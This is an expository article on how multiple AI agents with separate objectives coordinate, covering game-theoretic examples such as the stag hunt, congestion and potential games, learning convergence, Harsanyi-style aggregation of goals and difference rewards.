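# Collective goals and coordination among many AI agents without a single controlling objective

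## What coordination without a common objective means

Coordination without a common objective occurs when several agents, each with its own aim, fit their actions together without all trying to increase the same quantity. Drivers on a road do this, as do buyers and sellers in a market. The subject now has practical importance for artificial intelligence because people hand tasks to AI agents, which then work on the same calendar, code repository or budget as other people's agents. Some of these groups of agents serve their users well and others serve them badly, though nobody designed the groups to do either.

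*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes an invented but ordinary case. Four researchers have 92 computing jobs waiting to run overnight on one cluster. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in), and the budget is 100 million. Each researcher has an AI agent, which begins with only its own user's message. Nadia's forty jobs supply the evidence for a launch decision on Monday, and she wants as few gaps as possible. Viktor wants priority for ten runs that a paper needs, though the later ones add less. Omar's forty are routine checks, and he will give up as many as necessary. Rosa's job is the largest, at 90 million tokens, and can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes, and any agent can cancel any job. The paper describes the users as having "no built-in shared goal".

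Anyone who has read all four messages can find a decent plan. Nadia's jobs take 72 million tokens and five of Viktor's take 27 million, so these fit within the budget if Omar and Rosa stand aside, as both have offered to do. But no agent starts with all four messages. If each leaves its user's jobs running, all the jobs run at once and the budget runs out when they are about a third done. This can happen even if no agent is malicious or even especially selfish. Shared budgets also run out unexpectedly in ordinary use. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) repeats an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget.

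### Agents, objectives and who does the choosing

An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and affects its surroundings. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Game theorists call this a "strategy", and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the two words largely interchangeably. An agent's objective is the quantity that training or instructions push it to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the objective is given as a number called the reward. Nadia's agent instead has a few sentences of English about a meeting on Monday, and has to work out from them how much a missing job matters.

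An agent is independently trained if it learned without the partners it later meets. Self-driving cars from different makers are an example, and Dafoe and colleagues ask whether such cars could communicate well enough to drive in a close convoy. Independent training is different from having separate objectives. Two firms could train their cars separately but give them the same objective, and four copies of one model, which share all their training, can pursue different goals if four people instruct them.

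A single system with one objective has no other agents to coordinate with. Several agents have a shared reward when they all receive the same reward, like teammates in a video game. Both arrangements are single-objective optimisation, in which all behaviour is chosen to maximise one quantity. Agents with separate objectives, like the four on the cluster, each have their own reward or instructions, which may partly conflict with the others'.

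Paliskara and colleagues found that separate agents did worse than a coordinator, one agent that acts for every user at once. The coordinator does not quite have a single objective, however. Its instructions on the cluster end with "Do your best for everyone", which does not specify a quantity to maximize, so it must use its own judgement to weigh Nadia's interests against Viktor's. But it can see all four messages and settle the matter alone.

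Separate objectives are not necessarily opposed. Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a spectrum from pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps the rest, through mixed motives to pure conflict. Pure conflict is rare. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two options each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only at the third's expense.

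### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has terms for telling these situations apart. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. Under the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a bee or a firm can have payoffs if its behaviour consistently favours some outcomes over others, so a payoff need not represent a feeling. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do.

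*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes an example from Rousseau. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. It takes both hunters to catch a stag but only one to catch a hare. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter's best response is stag if the other hunts stag, since that yields 4 rather than 3, and hare if the other hunts hare, since that yields 3 rather than 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Both hunters are better off hunting stag, so switching together from hare to stag is a Pareto improvement, a change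 that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Neither hunter can bring about this change alone. Doubt about each other keeps them hunting hare, because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects to do better with hare.

Group welfare is any stated measure of how well the group does as a whole. The usual measure is the sum of the payoffs, which here is 8 for two stag hunters, 6 for two hare hunters and 3 for a mismatched pair. Any such measure requires a judgement about how one hunter's payoffs compare with the other's, and the sum treats a point as worth the same to both. Identifying the equilibria requires no such judgement, because each hunter compares only its own payoffs.

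The prisoner's dilemma looks similar and works differently. With the numbers Skyrms uses:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the prisoners' promises to each other as "cheap talk". In the stag hunt a promise can be enough, because a hunter who announces "stag" and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

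Small changes to a task can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) gives the example of two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone only sends the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. Without the dinner, each would rather sit back while the other rows, which makes the task a prisoner's dilemma.

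Repetition can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after each round the players have a 0.6 probability of meeting again, and that each either always defects or plays "trigger", cooperating until the other defects and defecting from then on. Two trigger players each get 3 per round over an expected 2.5 rounds, or 7.5. A defector facing a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7, while the trigger player gets 4. Two defectors get 5 each. The best response to trigger is now trigger, and the best response to defection is still defection, as in a stag hunt. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future dealings leaves the problem of cooperation unsolved but changes it from one of temptation to one of trust.

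Definitions of a social dilemma vary. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, follows one that includes any game where mutual cooperation beats the alternatives and there is either "greed" (a gain from defecting against a cooperator) or "fear" (a loss from cooperating with a defector). The stag hunt above qualifies because it has fear of 3, even though its greed is minus 1. A narrower definition includes only cases where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. This separates social dilemmas from coordination problems such as the stag hunt, which need different remedies. Agents in a coordination problem need a reason to expect the right action from one another, whereas agents in a social dilemma want to defect even when their expectations are correct.

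The night on the cluster contains some of each. Omar and Rosa are willing to give way, so somebody only has to find this out and act on it in time. Nadia and Viktor together want 126 million tokens when only 100 million are available, and more information can't remove the shortage of 26 million.

A shared reward does not guarantee coordination. In the game Hi-lo, both players receive 10 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Their interests are identical, yet both choosing the second option is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets nothing. A single system choosing for both players would have no reason to stay with the second option.

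### Four senses of "collective goal"

When people say that a team, a market or a swarm "wants" something, they can mean at least four things. Much confusion in the literature on AI groups comes from treating evidence for one of these meanings as evidence for another.

The plainest is a shared reward. The designers gave every agent the same quantity to increase, and one can look up what it is.

An agreed goal is one the agents settle on among themselves. If the four agents on the cluster exchanged messages and decided to finish Nadia's jobs first, that would be their goal for the night, though each would still answer to its own user. Philosophers have accounts of such goals that do not require a group mind. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises Michael Bratman's account, in which shared agency is built from individuals' interlocking plans.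 An agreed goal lasts as long as the agreement, and an agent may have reasons to break it.

A goal can also belong to a group agent, a group that is an agent in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the theory in a 2011 book, and *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) states its conditions. The entity must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions even while their members disagree about the organisation's direction. Workers on strike do not meet them, nor do villagers who jointly provide a public good, because they act together but the agents remain the individuals. List argues that group agents are real because social science cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as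 goal-directed, and we may provisionally believe in whatever our best explanations require. The main opponent in Fourie's survey is Velasquez, who holds that actions always originate in the members and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because it has no conscious mind to hold them.

We can ask when it is useful to describe a group as an agent without settling that dispute. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) ascribes agency to a group when treating it as a single rational agent correctly predicts its behavior, including after someone interferes with its parts. The paper's simplest example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. The critic learns to predict the reward, and the actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Neither pursues the reward itself, but the paper proves that in a one-step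 version the pair behaves as a single agent that does.

They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, voting on pollution levels, and tested whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict the result when the citizens' preferences changed. When the median vote decided, the model cut the prediction error by 89 per cent compared with a baseline that assumed no change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, it did 9 per cent worse than the baseline. The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple preferences, but the citizens were of the same kind in both cases, so whether a country behaved like a single agent depended on the voting rule.

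The weakest sense is the apparent goal, which only an observer reads into the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each soldier in a line of brave soldiers reasons that his own stand will make no difference, so they all run. A spectator would wrongly conclude that the army wanted to retreat, when every soldier would have preferred that they all stand and fight. It is easy to find a goal that fits what a group did because, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, anything maximises a quantity that never varies. A better test is to change the circumstances and see whether the group changes its behaviour in the way that would still reach the supposed goal. A group agent's goal should pass this test, which an apparent goal fails.

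The same caution applies to scores in experiments. Paliskara and colleagues graded each night on the cluster by the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable, using values that the agents never saw. The experimenters chose this measure of group welfare, and a team could score well on it without having it as a goal in any of the stronger senses.

### Where the research comes from

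Most of these questions are older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in what was then called distributed AI simulated groups of interacting programs, partly with tools from game theory. In the 1990s, their successors in multi-agent systems turned to designing markets, auctions and ways of sharing resources. Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 for studying agents with mixed motives as well as those with a common interest. Machine learning mostly focused on other problems, and its famous successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a rough keyword count by Dafoe and colleagues, 10 to 15 per cent of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

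Two 2020 documents tried to shift that attention. Clifton's agenda, from January, dealt with catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, such as destructive conflict and coercion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from December, named the wider field and sorted the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In it, Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished "vertical" coordination, getting one machine to do what its user intends, from "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose wishes all count. Vertical coordination does not guarantee horizontal coordination, since each agent on the cluster could serve its own user faithfully and the night could still be wasted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a teaching curriculum, adds a commercial reason to concentrate on mixed motives,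 namely that companies are more likely to work unprompted on making agents with a shared objective perform well.

Evidence on when agents with separate objectives coordinate well comes from mathematical theory, argument, training experiments, experiments with groups of language models, observation of agents in use, and comparison with human institutions and biological symbiosis.

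## Theory: when separate objectives behave like one objective

Agents that each pursue their own interests sometimes push a single quantity up or down together, as if they had all been told to. Economists explained why by studying traffic. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal analysed congestion games, in which travellers choose among shared roads and each road slows down as more people use it. He proved that these games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley extended his argument to a wider class called potential games.

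### Fifty drivers and two roads

Suppose 50 drivers each choose between two identical roads to work every morning, and a road with n drivers takes 20 + 1.6n minutes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used this game to test groups of language models, and some groups stayed stuck near a very uneven split. The mathematics assumes only that drivers want a shorter trip.

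With 25 drivers on each road, everyone takes 60 minutes. A driver who switches becomes the 26th on the other road and takes 61.6 minutes, so nobody gains by switching alone and the even split is a Nash equilibrium. If 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switches becomes the fourth on the other road and takes 26.4 minutes, saving 68.8.

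Rosenthal's potential function is calculated as if the drivers on a road arrived one at a time. The travel time is 21.6 minutes when the first driver arrives, 23.2 when the second arrives, and so on. The function is the sum of these times over both roads, shown here beside the actual total of everybody's travel time.

| Split | Potential | Total travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 47:3 | 2,814.4 | 4,548.8 |
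| 46:4 | 2,745.6 | 4,411.2 |
| 26:24 | 2,041.6 | 3,003.2 |
| 25:25 | 2,040.0 | 3,000.0 |

When one driver moves from the crowded road to the emptier one, the potential falls by 68.8, which is the travel time the driver saves. The move removes the 47th term from the crowded road's sum and adds a fourth term to the other road's sum, and those two terms are the driver's travel times before and after. The same holds for any driver and any split of drivers between the roads. In general, a game has a potential if there is a function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action.

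Every selfish move therefore lowers the potential. Since 50 drivers can be spread over two roads in only a finite number of ways, the moves must eventually stop, and they stop only where no driver can gain by switching. From a 47:3 split, it takes 22 moves to reach an even split. The time each of the 22 drivers saves at the moment of switching adds up to 774.4 minutes, which equals the total drop in the potential. Where a game has several equilibria, the argument proves only that the drivers stop at one of them.

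The drivers have to move one at a time, though. If all 47 see the same traffic report and switch together, they join the 3 already on the other road, and the potential rises from 2,814.4 to 3,040.

In a potential game, each agent's payoff equals the potential plus a term that the agent's own behaviour cannot change. The agent can ignore that term when choosing what to do. So if a designer replaced every agent's separate objective with the potential, as a shared reward, each agent would have the same reasons to act as before. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) spell this out for a more general case in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*.

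Whether the potential counts as a collective goal depends on the sense of the term. No driver has agreed to lower the potential or even heard of it, but it passes the test of changed circumstances. If one road narrows so that it takes 20 + 3.2n minutes, drivers who keep moving selfishly will settle at about two to one in favour of the wider road, the split at which the new potential is lowest. On the predictive view of Jørgensen and colleagues, this would be a reason to treat the drivers as a single agent. On List's conditions they are not one, because the group has neither a state that represents the potential nor a wish to reduce it.

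### The potential is not group welfare

In the table, the potential and the total travel time fall together because the total is always twice the potential minus 1,080. Drivers who unintentionally lower the potential therefore also lower the total travel time. This relation holds because the two roads are identical and their travel times rise linearly with traffic, and it need not hold for other roads.

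The standard example of separate objectives producing a worse result than a shared one goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A large crowd of drivers can choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it takes less than an hour unless everyone uses it. Each driver does at least as well on the second road, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and the average trip is an hour. If half the drivers took the first road instead, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only half an hour, and the average would fall to 3/4 of an hour. This is the best possible split, because the average, x² + (1 − x), is lowest at x = 1/2.

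This game also has a potential, x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1. Selfish moves reliably minimize this potential rather than total travel time, because a driver who joins the second road considers only their own travel time and ignores the delay they cause everyone else there.

The price of anarchy measures how much worse the worst equilibrium is than the best outcome the group could achieve. Here it is the ratio of average travel times, 1 hour divided by 3/4 of an hour, or 4/3. In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio for any road network where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic and no single driver makes a noticeable difference. The ratio can exceed 4/3 when congestion rises more steeply. If the second road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it at equilibrium, but the best split averages about 0.28 hours, so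 the ratio is about 3.5.

The prisoner's dilemma is an even starker case. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1 point, so the number of defectors is a potential function. As players improve their own payoffs, the number of defectors rises from 0 to 2 and the total payoff drops from 6 to 4. The players behave exactly as if they shared the objective of mutual defection.

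The potential leaves out the part of each player's payoff that only the other players can affect. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 2 extra points if the other cooperates. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call this the nonstrategic component. They prove that it doesn't affect which outcomes are equilibria but strongly affects how good those equilibria are. Without the 2 extra points, both players still defect, but mutual defection now gives each player 2 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so the equilibrium is the best outcome for both. The paper also shows, more generally, that changing a game's nonstrategic component can make its equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. The fact that a group has settled into an equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether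 the outcome is good.

### Games in which learning goes in circles

Many games have no potential. In one example, one player chooses a number x to make the product xy large, while the other chooses y to make it small. Both learn by gradient steps, repeatedly nudging their own number in the direction that helps at that moment. They start at x = 1 and y = 0. Since x is positive, the second player lowers y. Once y is negative, the first player lowers x past zero. The second player then raises y, and once y is positive, the first player raises x, which brings them back to where they began.

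If the steps are tiny, x² + y² never changes, so the two players travel round a circle and get no closer to the equilibrium at its centre, where both numbers are 0. With larger steps they drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the centre by about 1.005, so after 100 steps they are 64 per cent further away than at the start.

To see that no potential exists, let x and y each be 1 or −1, and start with x = −1 and y = 1. The first player gains 2 by switching x to 1, and the second then gains 2 by switching y to −1. The first gains 2 by switching x back, and the second gains 2 by switching y back. They are now at the starting point, so a potential would have to be unchanged, but the four gains would have raised it by 8.

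*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives a test for smooth games of this kind. The test compares how much a small rise in y changes the first player's incentive to raise x with how much a small rise in x changes the second player's incentive to raise y. In the game above, the two effects are +1 and −1. If both players had wanted xy to be large, both effects would have been +1, and xy would have been the potential. With many agents and many adjustable numbers, these effects fill a large table, which splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part, where the effects match, and an antisymmetric part, where they are opposite. A game with only the symmetric part is a potential game, and gradient learning in it amounts to descent on one function. When only the antisymmetric part is present, learning cycles and the game conserves a quantity,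 much as a planet in orbit conserves energy.

Most games have both parts. Balduzzi and colleagues used the split to design a correction to gradient learning that counteracts the rotation. They tested it on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce convincing fakes and another learns to spot them. On their small test problem, ordinary gradient learning failed completely, but the corrected version converged quickly. Computing the correction requires the objectives of both networks, which an engineer who trains both has. Two companies whose agents meet in a market generally could not compute it, because they don't have each other's objectives.

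Candogan and colleagues had already shown that any game with a finite number of actions, once its nonstrategic component is removed, is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, which is made up of cycles in which each player who moves gains. They illustrate this with three drivers choosing between two roads. The first driver wants to avoid both of the others. The second wants to avoid the third, but the third wants to be on the same road as the second, so these two can chase each other between the roads indefinitely. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that the smooth version is different, because one can always split the table of effects but cannot, in general, write the game itself as a potential game plus a purely rotating one.

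*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) shows that this cycling is common to a large family of standard learning methods. It proves that in every harmonic game, if learning is idealised as continuous, these methods keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. "No-regret" means that, over time, a learner does about as well as if it had picked the best single action in hindsight. Agents can therefore all learn competently by this reasonable standard and still never settle.

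### How much potential is enough?

Most games lie between the two pure types, so it would be useful to know how close a game must be to a potential game for learning to settle. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) define a score for this closeness. They split the payoff changes that players can bring about on their own into a potential part and a harmonic part, then divide the size of the potential part by the sum of the two sizes. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1, while matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, scores 0.

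They then generated random games, up to a million for each combination of players and actions, and ran a no-regret learning method on the games that had at least one suitable equilibrium. Learning rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and usually did when it was above 0.6. The average score fell as they added players or actions.

That last result is discouraging for large groups of agents, but it comes from games with random payoffs, and real situations have more structure. Bichler and colleagues scored standard auctions and found fairly high values for the ordinary kinds, in which only the winner pays. Learning converged in these auctions. It failed to converge in the all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids and the score is very low. The rules of a market therefore affect whether automated bidders' learning converges. A high score does not indicate a good outcome, as the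 prisoner's dilemma shows.

### Learning while the situation changes

The roads in the example above are the same every morning, but agents' actions usually change their surroundings, as when heavy use today wears out a road that people need tomorrow. A Markov game models this with a set of states, and the agents' actions affect both their immediate rewards and the next state. In a Markov potential game, a single function tracks the change in any agent's long-run reward when only that agent changes its policy.

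Leonardos and colleagues show by example that a game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game overall, because an agent's actions can also affect which state comes next. They also construct a Markov potential game in which the players' interests are directly opposed in some states. If each state is a potential game with respect to the agents' policies and the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next, then the whole game is a Markov potential game, provided that the potential is defined state by state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives this case.

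Leonardos and colleagues proved that, in games that qualify, agents reach an approximate equilibrium when they all update at once, each following the gradient of its own reward. Their bound on the number of updates grows with 1/ε², where ε is the most any agent could still gain by changing its policy alone, so halving ε raises the bound about fourfold. If the agents have to estimate their gradients from experience, the bound grows with 1/ε⁶, and halving ε raises it about 64-fold.

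Independent learning is much harder without a potential. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Foster and colleagues that achieving no regret with independent learners in general Markov games is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve all of them in a reasonable time.

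Recent work has tried to relax what the agents must know and how exact the potential must be. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows the potential function to be wrong by up to α. It shows that every finite Markov game fits this description for some α, and that a policy that optimises the function is an equilibrium to within α. This result is informative only if α is small compared with the rewards at stake, and the paper derives upper limits on α for congestion games and for teams whose members have slightly different rewards.

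Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, makes more realistic assumptions. At each step, each player sees only the current state and a single number, its own cost. The players don't communicate, and the system never resets. Maheshwari and colleagues had proved that learners with similar information eventually converge, but had not limited how long this takes. Etesami proves a loose limit, under which the average distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −2/15, apart from slowly growing factors. Halving the distance can therefore take about 180 times as many steps. If the players can hold their policies still while they collect data, the power is −1/4, and halving the distance can take about 16 times as many steps. Some fixed errors remain however long the players learn, including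 one that depends on α. One application, in which players send jobs to shared machines, resembles the overnight cluster described earlier.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) covers players who do not see the full state. Previous methods for this case had players share information, and the work involved grew exponentially with the number of players. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid both problems, but they need two strong assumptions. Each player's actions must affect only its own part of the state, so that players influence one another only through rewards, and old observations must quickly lose their relevance. They suggest the example of radio transmitters that share a channel.

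These theorems make it more plausible that independently trained agents could settle into stable behavior in shared environments such as networks and job queues. However, they only address distance from equilibrium, and agents can converge at the guaranteed rate to an inefficient equilibrium, like the one in Pigou's example where everyone takes the second road.

### Merging several goals into one

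The reverse question is whether several parties' goals can be combined into a single objective for one system to pursue. The classic answer is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person and the group as a whole rank gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

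Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the theorem for a machine that acts for two people, Alice and Bob. Each possible policy is a point on a chart, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because the machine could toss a coin to choose between any two policies, the points form a convex region, meaning one without dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of that region, where a straight line can always touch the edge without cutting into the region. The slope of that line gives the weights, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities.

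The theorem does not determine the weights, which are a matter for bargaining or ethics. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a machine that gives Alice a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0 can be Pareto-optimal. No one would expect Bob to agree to it. The argument for fixed weights also requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to each policy's outcomes, but people who disagree about what to do often disagree about the facts too.

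Critch worked out what happens when the two people have different beliefs. The best policy, judged by each person's own beliefs, still starts from a pair of weights, but it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine later observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives a probability of 0.8 to a supplier delivering on time while Bob gives it 0.2. If the delivery is on time, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the machine now counts Alice's interests four times as heavily as Bob's. If a second delivery, to which they gave the same probabilities, is also on time, the ratio becomes 16:1. If the first delivery is late instead, the ratio is 4:1 in Bob's favour.

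The reason is that people with different beliefs can both expect to gain from a bet. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90 per cent sure that it will look red, and Bob, who is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, though neither cares about the colour of cakes. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. Except at the exact weights where two options tie, it makes the same choice whatever the colour, either giving the whole cake to one person or cutting it in half. Critch proves that even in a tie it cannot give both of them an expected value of 27.

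To prove the general rule, Critch imagines that someone tossed a hidden coin before the start. If it landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the right one to pursue; if it landed tails, the same is true for Bob. An ideal planner who knows about the coin but hasn't seen how it landed will act just like the Pareto-optimal machine. Each observation is evidence about the coin, and the planner's confidence in heads rises and falls exactly as Alice's weight does. The machine therefore acts on a single objective in the imagined world, but in the real world its priorities change as it makes observations. Desai, Critch and Russell published the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), along with a small working agent that they tested in a simple environment.

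Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while cutting the cake in half would give them 40 in total. Both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and some of them conclude that a group should not act on a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs. Someone who wants the machine to maximise total welfare according to the best available evidence would reject Critch's rule here. Critch defends the rule on more practical grounds, because he wants rival parties, including states, to choose a shared system over competing ones, and they will judge the offer by their own beliefs.

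Critch also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from each other. If Alice knew that Bob had peeked at the cake, she should change her mind rather than bet. Once influence depends on stated beliefs, people also have a motive to misstate them. He lists both as unsolved problems.

### Giving each agent its own reward for a common purpose

Even with an agreed objective, a designer may want many agents to carry it out, each learning from its own reward. If every agent's reward is the group's score, agents in a large group learn slowly, because the score changes mostly because of what the others did. Rewarding each agent for its own success gives a clear signal, but can lead to the result in Pigou's two-road example, where each driver takes the road that is best for them and the group as a whole does worse.

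Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA looked for rewards that avoid both faults. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) states the two requirements: the reward must be aligned with the score of the whole system, and it must be learnable, meaning an agent can readily see how its behaviour affects its reward. One solution is the difference reward. Its formula, given in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, is the group's score minus the score the group would have had with this agent's action removed or replaced by a fixed default. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life" reward, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

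A small version of Pigou's roads shows the effect. Ten drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 10 minutes and a narrow one that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Let the group's score be minus the total travel time. If all ten take the narrow road, the total is 100 minutes, and a driver who switches to the wide road saves no time, so selfish drivers have no reason to switch. The lowest possible total is 75 minutes, with five drivers on each road.

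With difference rewards, the drivers spread out. When all ten are on the narrow road, their travel times total 100 minutes. Without one of them, the other nine would take 9 minutes each, or 81 in total. That driver's reward is therefore −19, for 10 minutes of its own time and 1 minute of delay to each of the nine others. On the wide road its reward would be −10, so switching raises its reward by 9 and cuts the group's total by the same 9 minutes, from 100 to 91. Drivers keep switching until five remain on the narrow road. Each of those five gets −9, which is better than −10, and a sixth would get −11, so no driver gains by switching.

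The two 9s match because the part the designer subtracts doesn't depend on what the driver does. Difference rewards therefore make this a potential game whose potential is the group's score. They also show each agent its own effect more clearly than a shared reward does. Suppose a driver stays on the wide road while three others switch to the narrow one, raising the narrow road's traffic from five to eight. The total goes from 75 to 84 minutes, so under a shared reward the driver loses 9 points without having done anything, while its difference reward stays at −10.

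*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) tested a new variant of this reward and a related one. Both did significantly better than Wolpert and Tumer's earlier designs, which had already beaten the plain shared reward. As with all selfish improvement in a potential game, agents can still settle at an equilibrium that is not the best one. The designer must also have a score for the whole group, be able to estimate what would have happened without each agent, and control every agent's reward. A company that trains its own fleet of delivery robots might manage all of this. For agents that belong to different people, the nearest equivalent is a charge from outside, such as a toll on the narrow road equal to the delay each driver causes the others.

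## Theory: how a group settles on one equilibrium among several

In the stag hunt, the hunters cannot tell from the payoffs alone which of the two equilibria to expect. If a hunter believes the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is worth hunting only if p is at least 3/4.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two attractions in a 1988 book. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, because both hunters do better there. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two options means that its action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag yields 2 and hare yields 3. If half a stag were worth 7 instead of 4, the confidence required to hunt stag would fall to 3/7, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.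 Some researchers define cooperation itself as reaching a good equilibrium rather than a bad one, so it matters which equilibrium a group reaches when the two attractions conflict.

The problem gets harder in larger groups. If a hunt needs all ten of its members, each hunter needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that all nine others will turn up. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 97 per cent likely to turn up. Skyrms finds the same point in David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

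### Rare errors over a long time

Two papers in *Econometrica* studied groups whose members learn from what others have done and sometimes make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population in which successful strategies spread while random mutations keep occurring. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) describes a model in which different individuals play each time, and each chooses the best reply to a sample of past play. In both models, as errors become very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. In games like the stag hunt, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Young interprets such an equilibrium as a convention, and groups of language models form conventions too.

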